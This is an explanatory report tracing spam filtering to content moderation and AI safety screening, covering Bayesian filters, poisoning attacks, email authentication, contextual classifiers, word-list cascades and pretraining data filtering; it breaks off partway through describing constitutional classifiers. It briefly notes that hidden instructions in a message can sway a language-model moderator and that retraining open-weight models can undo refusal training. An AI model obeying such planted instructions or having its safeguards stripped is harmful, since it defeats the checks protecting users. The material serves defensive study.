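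Learning from incoming mail also lets spammers influence the filter. When users report spam full of ordinary words, the filter starts to associate those words with spam and may flag ordinary email. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which this kind of poisoning raised the false-positive rate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a free Bayesian filter, useless. The attacker could also train it to block particular emails that the victim wanted.

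### Was the message the spammer's weak point?

Graham's essay opened by calling the message the spammer's "Achilles heel", because spammers could get round any other barrier but still had to deliver their message. A blogger replied in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* that the real opponents were spammers, who would adapt. The blogger predicted that Bayesian filters would stop working within a year of being widely adopted, because spam would come to look just like ordinary email, and recommended charging for email or relying on a web of trust between senders.

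Evidence about the sender was useful from the start. In one of Sahami and colleagues' tests, adding about 35 telltale phrases to the individual words left recall at 94.3%. When they also added about 20 other features, such as the type of domain that sent the email and whether it had attachments, recall rose to 98.3% and precision to 100%. Graham's filter also read the headers, which contain a lot of information about where an email came from.

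Early attempts to judge senders directly were crude. SpamCop, a blocklist of mail servers, relied on complaints from users and automated programs, according to Datamation. Graham considered blocklists, as internet providers used them, equivalent to very bad filters because they also blocked innocent people whose provider was on the list. But he thought a learned filter could use blocklists as one piece of evidence among many.

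To judge senders fairly, a provider first has to know who they are, and email was originally easy to forge. Three standards now address this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against a key published by the domain.
- DMARC checks that the address the recipient sees matches a domain that passed one of the other two checks, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

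None of these shows that an email is wanted, because a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly. Authentication attaches a record of past behaviour, or reputation, to a domain, so that a spammer can't easily take advantage of a bank's reputation. Companies that run AI models can keep a similar record for each account. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, lists the internet address, the domain, authentication and users' feedback among the signals that Gmail's filters use.

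Gmail has since made authentication compulsory for large senders. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced the rules with Yahoo's support, and they took effect in February 2024. They apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day. According to Mailgun, Yahoo has no fixed number and expects any organisation that regularly sends mass email to comply.

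Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires these senders to use all three standards and to let people unsubscribe from marketing email with one click. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender with 5,000 messages in people's inboxes, that limit is 15 reports. Delivery gets worse as the rate rises, and a sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems. In November 2025 Google began enforcing the rules more strictly, temporarily or permanently rejecting mail that breaks them.

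A mail server can reject a message because its sender hasn't set up authentication, regardless of the wording. An innocent newsletter may bounce for this reason, which is a false positive from the reader's point of view, but the sender gets an error code that identifies the problem. Someone whose email is blocked because of a word it contains usually gets no such explanation.

Google's figures suggest that the rules changed senders' behaviour. Kumaran says an earlier requirement for some form of authentication cut the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites a further 65% reduction under the new rules, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Many unauthenticated messages were legitimate mail from careless senders, so neither figure measures how much spam disappeared.

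Authentication and reputation have made forgery harder and given providers evidence that doesn't depend on wording, so Graham was wrong that spammers could get round every barrier except a content filter. But providers still need to read the message, because a new domain has little reputation and a hijacked account still has its owner's good reputation. Gmail has kept improving its text analysis, first with RETVec and then with a large language model trained on spam.

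### Gmail's current figures and the scams that remain

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Phishing emails trick people into giving up passwords or money. Ten million a minute is 14.4 billion a day. If that were 99.9% of the total, about 14 million a day would still get through, or roughly one every six months for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users.

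Many people would say they see more spam than Google's 99.9% figure implies. Google doesn't explain how it counts the spam it misses. It also gives no false-positive rate, so the figure is closer to a claim about recall than a full measure of the filter's accuracy.

Google's figures for improvements are also hard to interpret. Wen (2024) says in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that the new language model blocks 20% more spam than before. But Google had already claimed in 2022 to block more than 99.9% of spam, so there was almost no room for the share it blocks to rise by 20%. The 20% may refer to spam that the older models missed, as RETVec's 38% did in its developers' own test, but Wen doesn't say so.

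The blogger's prediction was clearly wrong for Gmail, even though spammers did adapt. The recommendation of a web of trust looks better in hindsight, since authentication and reputation serve a similar purpose. Graham also misjudged where filtering would work best. He doubted that network-wide filters could succeed and preferred a separate filter for each user, mainly because spammers would need much longer to test their emails against many different filters. But a provider as large as Gmail can use one person's report to protect millions of others.

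The scams that still circulate tend to use ordinary language. Wen names three that were common in late 2024. Some scammers send a fake invoice and hope the victim will phone to dispute it. Others pretend to be a celebrity or claim that one has endorsed a product. Others threaten violence or the release of damaging material, sometimes including the victim's home address and a photograph of the house. Fake invoices are especially hard to filter because real invoices use the same words, and a phone number gives the filter no suspicious link to check.

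Spammers can also use language models to write their messages. *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group in June 2026, accusing it of using Gemini, Google's own AI model, to help build spam messages. A model can easily reword a scam thousands of times, which makes any one phrase less useful to a filter, but it can't give a new domain a good reputation.

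### Why email could make the switch

A learned filter needs many examples, and spam is common enough to provide them. Graham received about 1,750 spams a month, so he could collect 4,000 in under ten weeks. A platform where one message in 10,000 is harmful would have to search 40 million messages to find 4,000 harmful ones.

Users also label spam for free. Graham proposed giving everyone two delete buttons, one for ordinary email and one for spam, so that clearing an inbox would train the filter. The labels are noisy, but the recipient is the right judge, because spam is largely whatever the recipient doesn't want. Users can't judge as easily whether a message is a disguised arms deal or contains a reclaimed slur. Gmail now receives so many spam reports that it needs software to read them, and Wen says the new language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Gmail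 did before.

Fast feedback matters because attacks change quickly. Google says 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Spammers have to send huge numbers of emails to make money, so the first recipients to report a campaign can protect people who haven't received it yet. When someone sends a single threatening message, a filter has no earlier reports of it to learn from.

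Email providers could also start with an imperfect filter, because a person can delete a missed spam in about a second and retrieve a legitimate email from the spam folder. Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that being able to retrieve blocked mail was essential. When they assumed that the program would delete blocked mail unseen, and treated losing a legitimate email as 999 times as bad as missing a spam, using no filter was better than using either the Bayesian filter or Outlook's patterns.

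Even a filter that misses some spam hurts spammers, because they rely on tiny response rates. Graham put the best rates at about 15 replies per million emails. If a filter stops 99% of a campaign, the sender must send 100 times as many emails to get the same number of replies. Such a filter helps much less against a scammer who needs only one frightened person to pay a fake invoice.

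## Replacing lists with classifiers that read context: content moderation

Graham's spam filter weighed many words in an email, but each word counted the same regardless of the words around it. "Smack" would have had a single spam probability, although it can mean heroin or a slap. A contextual classifier uses the surrounding words to determine how "smack" affects the score.

### From words to a score

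Compare "My dealer gave me some smack" with "My brother gave me a smack". A word list that contains "smack" flags both.

A contextual classifier first splits the post into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. At this point "smack" has the same numbers in both sentences. The classifier then updates each word's numbers by mixing in its neighbours' numbers, usually through a calculation called attention, which gives more weight to the most relevant neighbours. After several rounds, "smack" has different numbers in the two sentences.

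Real models use hundreds of numbers per word, and few have a meaning a person could name. In a toy version with two, the first could stand for drugs and the second for hitting. Suppose "smack" starts at (2, 2), and its important neighbours average (3, 0) in the dealer sentence and (0, 3) in the brother sentence. If the new value is 60% the word's starting value and 40% its neighbours' average, "smack" becomes (2.4, 1.2) in the dealer sentence and (1.2, 2.4) in the brother sentence.

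The classifier then calculates a score for each category, such as drugs, threats or hate. It multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a total, *z*, which it converts to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

If the drugs category has weights of 3 and −3 and a constant of −1, *z* is 2.6 for the dealer sentence and −4.6 for the brother sentence, which gives scores of 0.93 and 0.01. A real classifier does the same calculation with numbers that represent the whole post, not just one word.

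Many thousands of times during training, the program compares its score for a labelled post with the label and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. It is not given the written rules that the labellers followed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the program has to infer them from what the harmful examples have in common.

### Thresholds, and how Bluesky uses them

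A platform can set two thresholds for each category. It might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a moderator, and leave the rest alone. If the score is a true probability, the best threshold for removal depends only on the costs of the two errors:

threshold = cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a miss)

If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 0.9. But a classifier's scores can be far too high where harm is rare, as Graham's would be. The builder therefore needs to read a sample of posts from each score range before choosing a threshold.

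Bluesky has nearly 40 million users and publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can check how its system works. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.6 million of these labels from 2025. For images and video, Bluesky uses Hive, a commercial classifier that scores each picture on about a hundred visual categories. A program called Automod then applies fixed rules to the scores. In the code Bluesky published in 2024, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 gives the post a "self-harm" label. By default, users see a warning before a post with that label, while the "porn" label hides a post entirely.

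Bluesky reports that people apply the labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" by hand. The median delay before a label was applied was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". People therefore still make the judgments that depend most on wording and context.

Singh's team read 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and agreed about 83.7% of them. The sample was split about equally among nine labels. Weighting the results by how often Bluesky used each label raises the figure to about 95%, because "porn" was by far the most common label and the team agreed with every example they checked. Recall was much lower. Among 1,000 random posts, the team found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true recall could be from about 9% to 42%. All six had automatic labels. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts that needed a manual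 label, probably because moderators mostly see what users report.

To find out what the automatic system was missing, the team looked for unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones and found 36 that they judged harmful. For 22 of these, Hive's score was at least 0.55 but below Automod's threshold. Hive gave the other 14 a high score in a category for which Automod had no rule. Lower thresholds would catch more of the first group but would also produce more false positives, and they would not catch the second group.

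### Giving a language model the policy

Some newer classifiers are language models that read the platform's rules along with the post. According to Chance and Chang, platforms are turning to these models while Perspective, an older toxicity classifier, is being phased out. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the model receives an instruction, the policy and the post, then estimates the probability that the post violates the policy. The platform applies a threshold to that probability, as it would to any other classifier's score.

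OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, also writes out its reasoning. A forum could give it the policy "Remove offers to buy or sell illegal drugs. Allow song lyrics, jokes and requests for help with addiction." Under that policy, the model should allow "My dealer gave me some smack", because the writer isn't offering to buy or sell anything. A classifier trained to detect any mention of drugs would flag that sentence.

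| | Trained classifier | Language model with a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap per post, but needs thousands of labelled examples first | Needs few or no examples, but much more computing per post |
| Speed | Fast enough to check every post | Often too slow to check every post before it appears |
| Explanation | A score for each category | A verdict, often with written reasons |
| Changing the rules | Label new examples and retrain | Edit the policy |

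Classifiers that read context can require a lot of computing. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. To save time and money, it uses small classifiers to choose which content a larger model reads, and sometimes lets the larger model check content after the user has seen it. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a single H100 data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and a smaller version responds faster. In the field study for *Promptimizer*, in which people built personal comment filters, access to commercial language models cost about $20–30 per participant per week.

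Rules are easy to edit, and platforms can use ready-made ones, such as the safety policies that OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers as prompts. Getting the intended result is harder. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, 37 non-programmers had trouble refining their filters, whether they labelled examples, wrote rules or instructed a language model. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy can never fully control how a model moderates.

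OpenAI's own tests support some of that caution. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that required a model to apply several policies at once and counted it correct only if it got all of them right. The larger model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. This scoring is strict enough that a model with 86% accuracy on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time, if its errors were independent. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat a model that works directly from the policy.

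### Tests on the same posts

*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of language models with word lists. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues wanted to find tweets about opioids so that health researchers could follow the overdose crisis. They collected all 5,895 tweets containing "smack" from a 1% sample of Twitter in September 2022. One researcher labelled every tweet and found 28 about opioids. Four language models then reasoned about whether each tweet was about opioids and answered yes, no or unsure.

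| Method | Tweets flagged | About opioids | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list containing "smack" | 5,895 | 28 | 0.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 32 | 23 | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 25 | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 27 | 38% | 96% |

GPT-5 reduced the false positives from 5,867 to five, and the researcher had been unsure about all five. The word list had perfect recall only because every tweet in the test contained the listed word.

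A second test removed that advantage. It compared the models with six published lists of opioid terms on 4,062 tweets that nobody had selected by keyword. The models found 69–97% of the opioid tweets, while the lists found 5–39%. Four of the lists were more precise than any of the models, at 84–100% compared with 79% for GPT-5. This may overstate the lists' precision, because the team labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged but only a small sample of those it had cleared, and many of the lists' false positives would be among the cleared tweets. GPT-4's recall is probably overstated for the same reason. Still, a short list of unambiguous drug names could easily be more precise than a language model, while missing most of the slang.

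Comparisons with older trained classifiers are less one-sided. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compares Detoxify, an older family of toxicity classifiers, with Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice or a probability. The table gives F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

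| Dataset | Measure | Jev | Laya | Best Detoxify version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, 14,046 tweets | Accuracy | 74.4% | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| | F1 | 66.1% | 50.8% | 65.7% |
| HateXplain, 14,123 posts | Accuracy | 59.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| | F1 | 65.5% | 11.3% | 57.0% |

Jev was clearly better than Detoxify only on HateXplain's F1, and Laya was mostly worse. A builder with a good trained classifier can't assume that a model that accepts instructions will do better.

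*Optimus* (2025) reports a much wider gap. Its classifiers, based on the language model LLaMA-2-Chat, averaged an F1 of 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective. Half the samples in that test were toxic, so the scores would be lower on ordinary traffic.

Violations of community rules are harder to detect than general toxicity. Mazzoni and Failla also used 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments. One comment in each pair broke a rule of its community, and the model had to name the rule a comment broke or answer that it broke none. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with its full context.

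Showing Jev how moderators had decided five similar cases raised its score on the Reddit test from 48.4% to 53.6%. On a test of Facebook's hate-speech policy, which had 41 categories, doing so raised its score from 29.4% to 51.6%. Past decisions may show how moderators interpret a rule, which its text alone doesn't, but they may also lead Jev to repeat the moderators' mistakes.

Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which posts people should review. Jev classified 86.7% of 3,689 Bluesky posts correctly. Its confidence was at least 0.8 for 71.9% of the posts, and it classified 94.3% of those correctly, compared with about two thirds of the rest. A platform could act automatically on the confident decisions and send the others to moderators. The same cut-off would be a poor choice for the Reddit rules, where only 67.6% of Jev's confident decisions were right.

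### What the text doesn't reveal

Many platform rules depend on what the writer meant. Under its guidelines, for instance, Instagram may allow hate speech that someone shares to challenge it, and asks the user to make that intent clear. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media*, point out that a classifier has only evidence of intent, and often very little. ToxicBERT, an older classifier, flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. A newer model would probably recognise the exaggeration, but the same sentence could be a real threat from a violent partner.

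Training data rarely helps classifiers read context. Wang, Koneru and colleagues reviewed 42 datasets of abusive posts. The instructions to labellers mentioned intent in 20 datasets, and labellers saw some context, such as the conversation, in 15. Only three datasets had both and also had labellers identify the target. The team suggests that platforms could sometimes ask users why they are posting. That could help people who quote abuse to condemn it, though abusers can lie.

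Missing context can also produce many false positives. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) tested two language models on chat from two Twitch channels without giving them information about each community's habits, such as whether regular viewers treat an insult as a running joke. The models caught 81–90% of the toxic messages, but only 25–37% of their flags were correct.

In the Bluesky audit, Singh's team agreed with 90.9% of the labels on original posts but only 71.5% of those on replies, which they read without the rest of the thread. Most of that gap comes from replies more often carrying the disputed "rude" and "intolerant" labels, rather than from the missing context. For "intolerant" and "threat", the team agreed slightly more often on replies than on original posts. Still, the annotators noted in many cases that they needed more context, so a builder should give the classifier the thread and test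 whether it helps. On the Reddit rules, full context added less than three percentage points to GPT-5.2's score.

### Languages, labels and drift

Evidence about other languages is patchy. In *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), the best language models averaged an F1 of at most 0.80 on harmful Chinese text, even with extra background knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on fraud, at 0.65. Without a matching English test, these figures don't show that Chinese is harder.

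OpenAI's 14-language test of gpt-oss-safeguard measured general knowledge, not moderation. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba less well will probably make more mistakes moderating Yoruba posts, but a platform with Yoruba speakers needs to test it on real posts to find out.

Some apparent classifier errors are disagreements about the correct label. When a second researcher labelled 2,000 of Carpenter's tweets, the two researchers' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All four models flagged one tweet that the first researcher had marked as unrelated to opioids. It mentioned "actavis", the name of a company that used to make codeine cough syrup, and the researchers concluded that the models were probably right.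 When people disagree this often, a small difference between two classifiers' scores may mean little.

A classifier can also become less accurate when the text it reads changes. *HateBench* (2025) tested Perspective on text written by language models. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of the harmless text from GPT-3.5 as harmless, but only 46.3% of the harmless text from GPT-4. Swearing appeared in 53% of the harmless GPT-4 samples, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, which probably explains much of the drop. A platform whose users start writing posts with a new AI model could see a similar jump in false positives, so it needs to check its thresholds regularly against new samples.

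### Contesting a score

A classifier's score is harder to contest than a listed word, even when the classifier is more accurate. If a forum deletes a post because it contains "smack", the writer can explain that it meant a slap. A writer whose post is deleted for a drugs score of 0.97 has nothing specific to answer. Bluesky published its threshold of 0.96, but users can't tell from it why Hive scored a picture higher.

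The reasons a model writes may not be the real reasons for its decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy it received. Chance and Chang found a related problem when they asked models whether slurs were reclaimed or derogatory. After they added definitions to the prompt, the models used words from those definitions in their explanations, and "reclamatory" became prominent even in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. The definitions made GPT-4o more accurate but Llama 3 less accurate, so a more official-sounding explanation didn't guarantee a better decision.

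A person reviewing an appeal can judge the post afresh without understanding the score. Bluesky mostly used the label "sexual-figurative" after users appealed against automatic labels on their artwork, according to its report on 2024. Singh's team agreed with 95.5% of the "sexual-figurative" labels they checked. But the label was applied a median of 10.8 days after posting, and by then most of the picture's potential viewers had probably moved on to other posts.

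A user can cite a published policy in an appeal. Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, uses a public definition of hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed slurs don't fit that definition, yet the model often flagged them as hate. A user could make the same argument without knowing anything about the model's weights. WildGuard labels a message only as harmful or not, without naming the category, so the user can't tell which rule to argue about.

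The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and disclose their use of automated tools. Singh and colleagues cite studies that found gaps in what platforms report. Even complete reports don't guarantee that a platform can fix the mistakes they reveal. Chance and Chang added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language was allowed. The model's average score then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It wrongly flagged fewer people but became more likely to miss real abuse.

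## Deciding where a word list still belongs

Adding an entry to a word list affects only the messages that contain it, whereas changing one rule in a model's policy can upset its other decisions, as happened with ShieldGemma. The list's owner can search past traffic for messages that would match before switching the new entry on. A word list also gives the same message the same result every time. Instructions hidden in a message can sway a language model that is checking it, but they can't stop a string match from finding a listed word.

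Even a terrible list has these advantages, so they don't settle whether to use one. They matter most when the owner wants to find an exact string, when a crude fix today is better than a good one next month, when outsiders must be able to check the rule, or when the list only selects text for a better check.

### Searching for an exact string

A company that has leaked a password can search its outgoing messages for that password. A match is a problem whatever the rest of the message says, so nobody has to judge the context.

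*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the study of the C4 web collection, includes a search of this kind. A model trained on a test's answers can score well by copying them, so the researchers searched C4 for exact matches to test items, ignoring only capitals and punctuation. For tests in which a model writes summaries or descriptions, they found between 2% and 25% of the expected answers. The search misses reworded copies, so the true figures may be higher.

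A list can also be very broad if a false positive does almost no harm. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes experiments with training data that must avoid the behaviour under study. Each behaviour has a list of 7 to 45 strings, and the one for drunk driving includes "car", "road" and "beer". That list would be absurd on a chat platform, but in the experiments that use it as a filter, a false match removes only one row of training data.

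### Blocking something in a hurry

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that certain names ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer* reports that any prompt containing "David Mayer", or the name of either of two law professors, produced an error message and closed the chat. Willison (2024) lists six such names and notes that many belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them.

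One of the blocked names was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false statements. In a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards dates the filter to April 2023, after Hood and OpenAI settled. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user. That would explain why 404 Media got the same error after typing the name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it, since only the reply would have contained the name.

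A name block was defensible as an emergency measure because OpenAI could add a name quickly and had no sure way to stop a model inventing things about one person. But the harm came from false statements about Hood, and the filter also blocked true statements about him and anything about other people named Brian Hood. Techdirt suggests that the "David Mayer" entry may have concerned a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists, which also matched names, had confused with a member of ISIS. According to Willison, the block covered only the consumer apps, so businesses using the same models through OpenAI's API didn't have this protection.

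The filter was still running more than a year and a half after it began. An expiry date on each entry would have made someone reconsider it sooner. A clearer error message would have spared users from guessing. 404 Media found five threads about David Mayer on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

### Letting outsiders check the rule

The word list used to filter C4 and the scripts for building the collection were public, so researchers could rebuild C4 without the list and see exactly what it had removed.

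The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. They averaged about 1,400 words, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed, and a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Because the list also disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, the researchers recommended against using blocklists to build such collections. They warned that models trained on the filtered text would work poorly on text from and about minorities.

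By then, developers had already trained well-known models such as Google's T5 on C4, and a public word list helps only if someone checks it before training.

Replacing the list with another filter may not remove the bias. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the reports' filtering methods. The methods reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups more under-represented. Finer filtering may help. As its title indicates, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens (words or pieces of words), so a whole page need not be discarded for one bad passage.

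Censors can use the same tools as safety teams. *Position* (2026) warns that keyword matching makes it easy to remove a particular historical event from training data, while model-based filters can remove whole viewpoints. Readers could at least identify the missing event from a published word list, but they couldn't tell from a classifier's weights which viewpoint its owner had trained it to suppress.

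### Using a list to choose what a classifier reads

In a cascade, a cheap first check decides which messages a costlier one examines. A harmful message has to get through both stages to be caught, so their recalls multiply:

recall of the cascade = recall of the list × recall of the classifier on what the list selects

If the list selects 90% of harmful messages and the classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. If the list selects only 60%, the cascade can catch at most 60%, even with a perfect classifier. A first-stage list should therefore be much broader than one that blocks messages by itself.

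Suppose a platform carries ten million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and a classifier costs $1 per 1,000 messages. The broad list below selects 10% of all messages and 90% of the harmful ones. The narrow list, taken from the worked example, has 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Running either list costs too little to matter.

| | No list | Broad list first | Narrow list first |
|---|---|---|---|
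| Messages the classifier reads | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,590 |
| Daily cost | $10,000 | $1,000 | $101 |
| Harmful messages caught | 950 | 855 | 570 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 145 | 430 |

The broad list saves $9,000 a day but misses 95 more harmful messages, a saving of about $95 per extra miss. That is worth it for spam but not for death threats. Moving from the broad list to the narrow one saves only about $3 per extra miss, which is hard to justify for either. If the classifier's price fell by a factor of ten, the broad list would save less than $10 per extra miss, so it may no longer make sense next year.

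A cascade can also reduce false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it raises about 100,000 false alarms a day on its own, and about 10,000 when it checks only the messages that the broad list catches. The real reduction is probably smaller, because harmless messages that contain listed words are the ones a classifier is most likely to flag wrongly.

One way to design a broad list is to set a target for recall and a limit on how much data it filters out. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a list with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to find text about AI turning against people. The researchers aimed to flag all 230 of their labelled examples while filtering less than 10% of the training data. Because those examples shaped the list, measuring its recall on new documents would require a separate set of labelled examples.

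### A cascade that removed biology from training data

The best-documented cascade of this kind screens a model's training data, not its users' prompts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, which can quickly undo training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. They removed text on dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the rest.

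To build the list, they had a language model extract scientific terms from 15,231 research papers on sensitive subjects, then asked it whether each term was relevant by itself. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The remaining 6,178 terms were still broad and included "coronaviruses", "vertebrate cells" and "bioinformatics".

Documents with at least two listed terms went to the second stage, a small trained classifier. The list escalated 8.42% of documents in the main training data and 9.36% in a smaller, higher-quality batch used last in training. The classifier's threshold was only 0.0105, so even a slight sign of danger was enough to remove a document. The classifier still kept nearly half of the escalated documents in the final batch and removed 4.96% of that batch overall.

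On test documents, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44–58%. But the test couldn't measure how often the list missed relevant web pages that used other words, because it included only web pages the list had already flagged. The scientific papers were also a weak test of recall, since they came from the same collection that supplied the terms.

The trained models give better evidence. In the table, lower biology scores are better, and random guessing would score 25%. The multiple-choice test leaves out questions that models could answer from the options alone. The completion test never presents the options side by side.

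| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List alone, with the classifier added for the final batch | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The list alone removed about as much of the target knowledge as the cascade did. The classifier protected other knowledge by about two percentage points, and most of that came from one of the four general tests. The crude list did so little damage because there was plenty of other text to train on, but a person whose message disappears has no such substitute.

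The list also saved a lot of computing, though how much depends on whether you count calculations or chip time. Filtering took less than 1% as many calculations as training, but it occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half. That is about 2,900 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model. If even half of the filtering time went on the classifier, running the classifier on every document would have taken roughly as many chip-hours as training the model.

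The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, such as a search result.

Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic text. In the 2026 version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for behaviour such as insulting people, which needs no special knowledge. Precise facts also suit a word list, because they usually come with technical terms.

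Hacking may fall somewhere in between. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from an open model's training data. The released model solved 81% of tasks in a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no sensible filter would remove.

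### When the classifier can read everything

A cascade needs a list only if the classifier takes too much compute to run on all the text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that used the least compute was a list of names, which scored each document by the density of matches and so avoided C4's bias against long pages. But a small trained classifier used little enough compute to scan the whole collection.

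The team then tried the list alongside the classifier, so that either could flag a document. A list used this way can't lower recall, but it brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained the names. The team decided to use only the classifier.

Another cascade used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as its second stage. Sonnet had scored best on labelled examples, with an F1 of 0.96 to the small classifier's 0.94. Yet a model trained on data filtered by this cascade did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The labelled examples were synthetic, and Sonnet may have misclassified real documents because they were different. A builder should therefore test the whole cascade on real text, even if each stage has done well separately.

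### Keep, demote or remove

- Keep a list that acts by itself if the string is unwanted in any context, such as a leaked password or a slur that a user has chosen never to see.
- Keep an emergency rule if waiting would be worse, but give each entry an owner, an expiry date and an error message that users can understand.
- Demote a list to the first stage of a cascade if its matches need judgement and the classifier costs too much to run on everything. Broaden it first, and measure its recall on harmful messages that nobody used to build it.
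- Remove a list if a classifier can read every message and the list finds almost nothing harmful that the classifier misses.
- Remove any single entry that produces many alarms and no harmful messages in a large sample.

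## Screening requests to frontier AI models

Companies that run frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, screen both what users ask and what the model answers. The screen has to act before the answer is complete, because once a model has explained how to make a weapon, the person who asked has the instructions. A social network, by contrast, can remove a harmful post an hour late and still keep most potential readers from seeing it. The screen also has to let through questions from students, nurses and chemists, which use many of the same words as dangerous ones.

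### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds such a screen. Anthropic first writes rules on allowed and disallowed content, which it calls the classifier's constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules disallow, for example, acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, but allow listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. Sharma's team considers the rules on allowed content essential for limiting needless refusals.

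The developers then turn the rules into a classifier in five steps.

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes questions for every category, allowed and disallowed.
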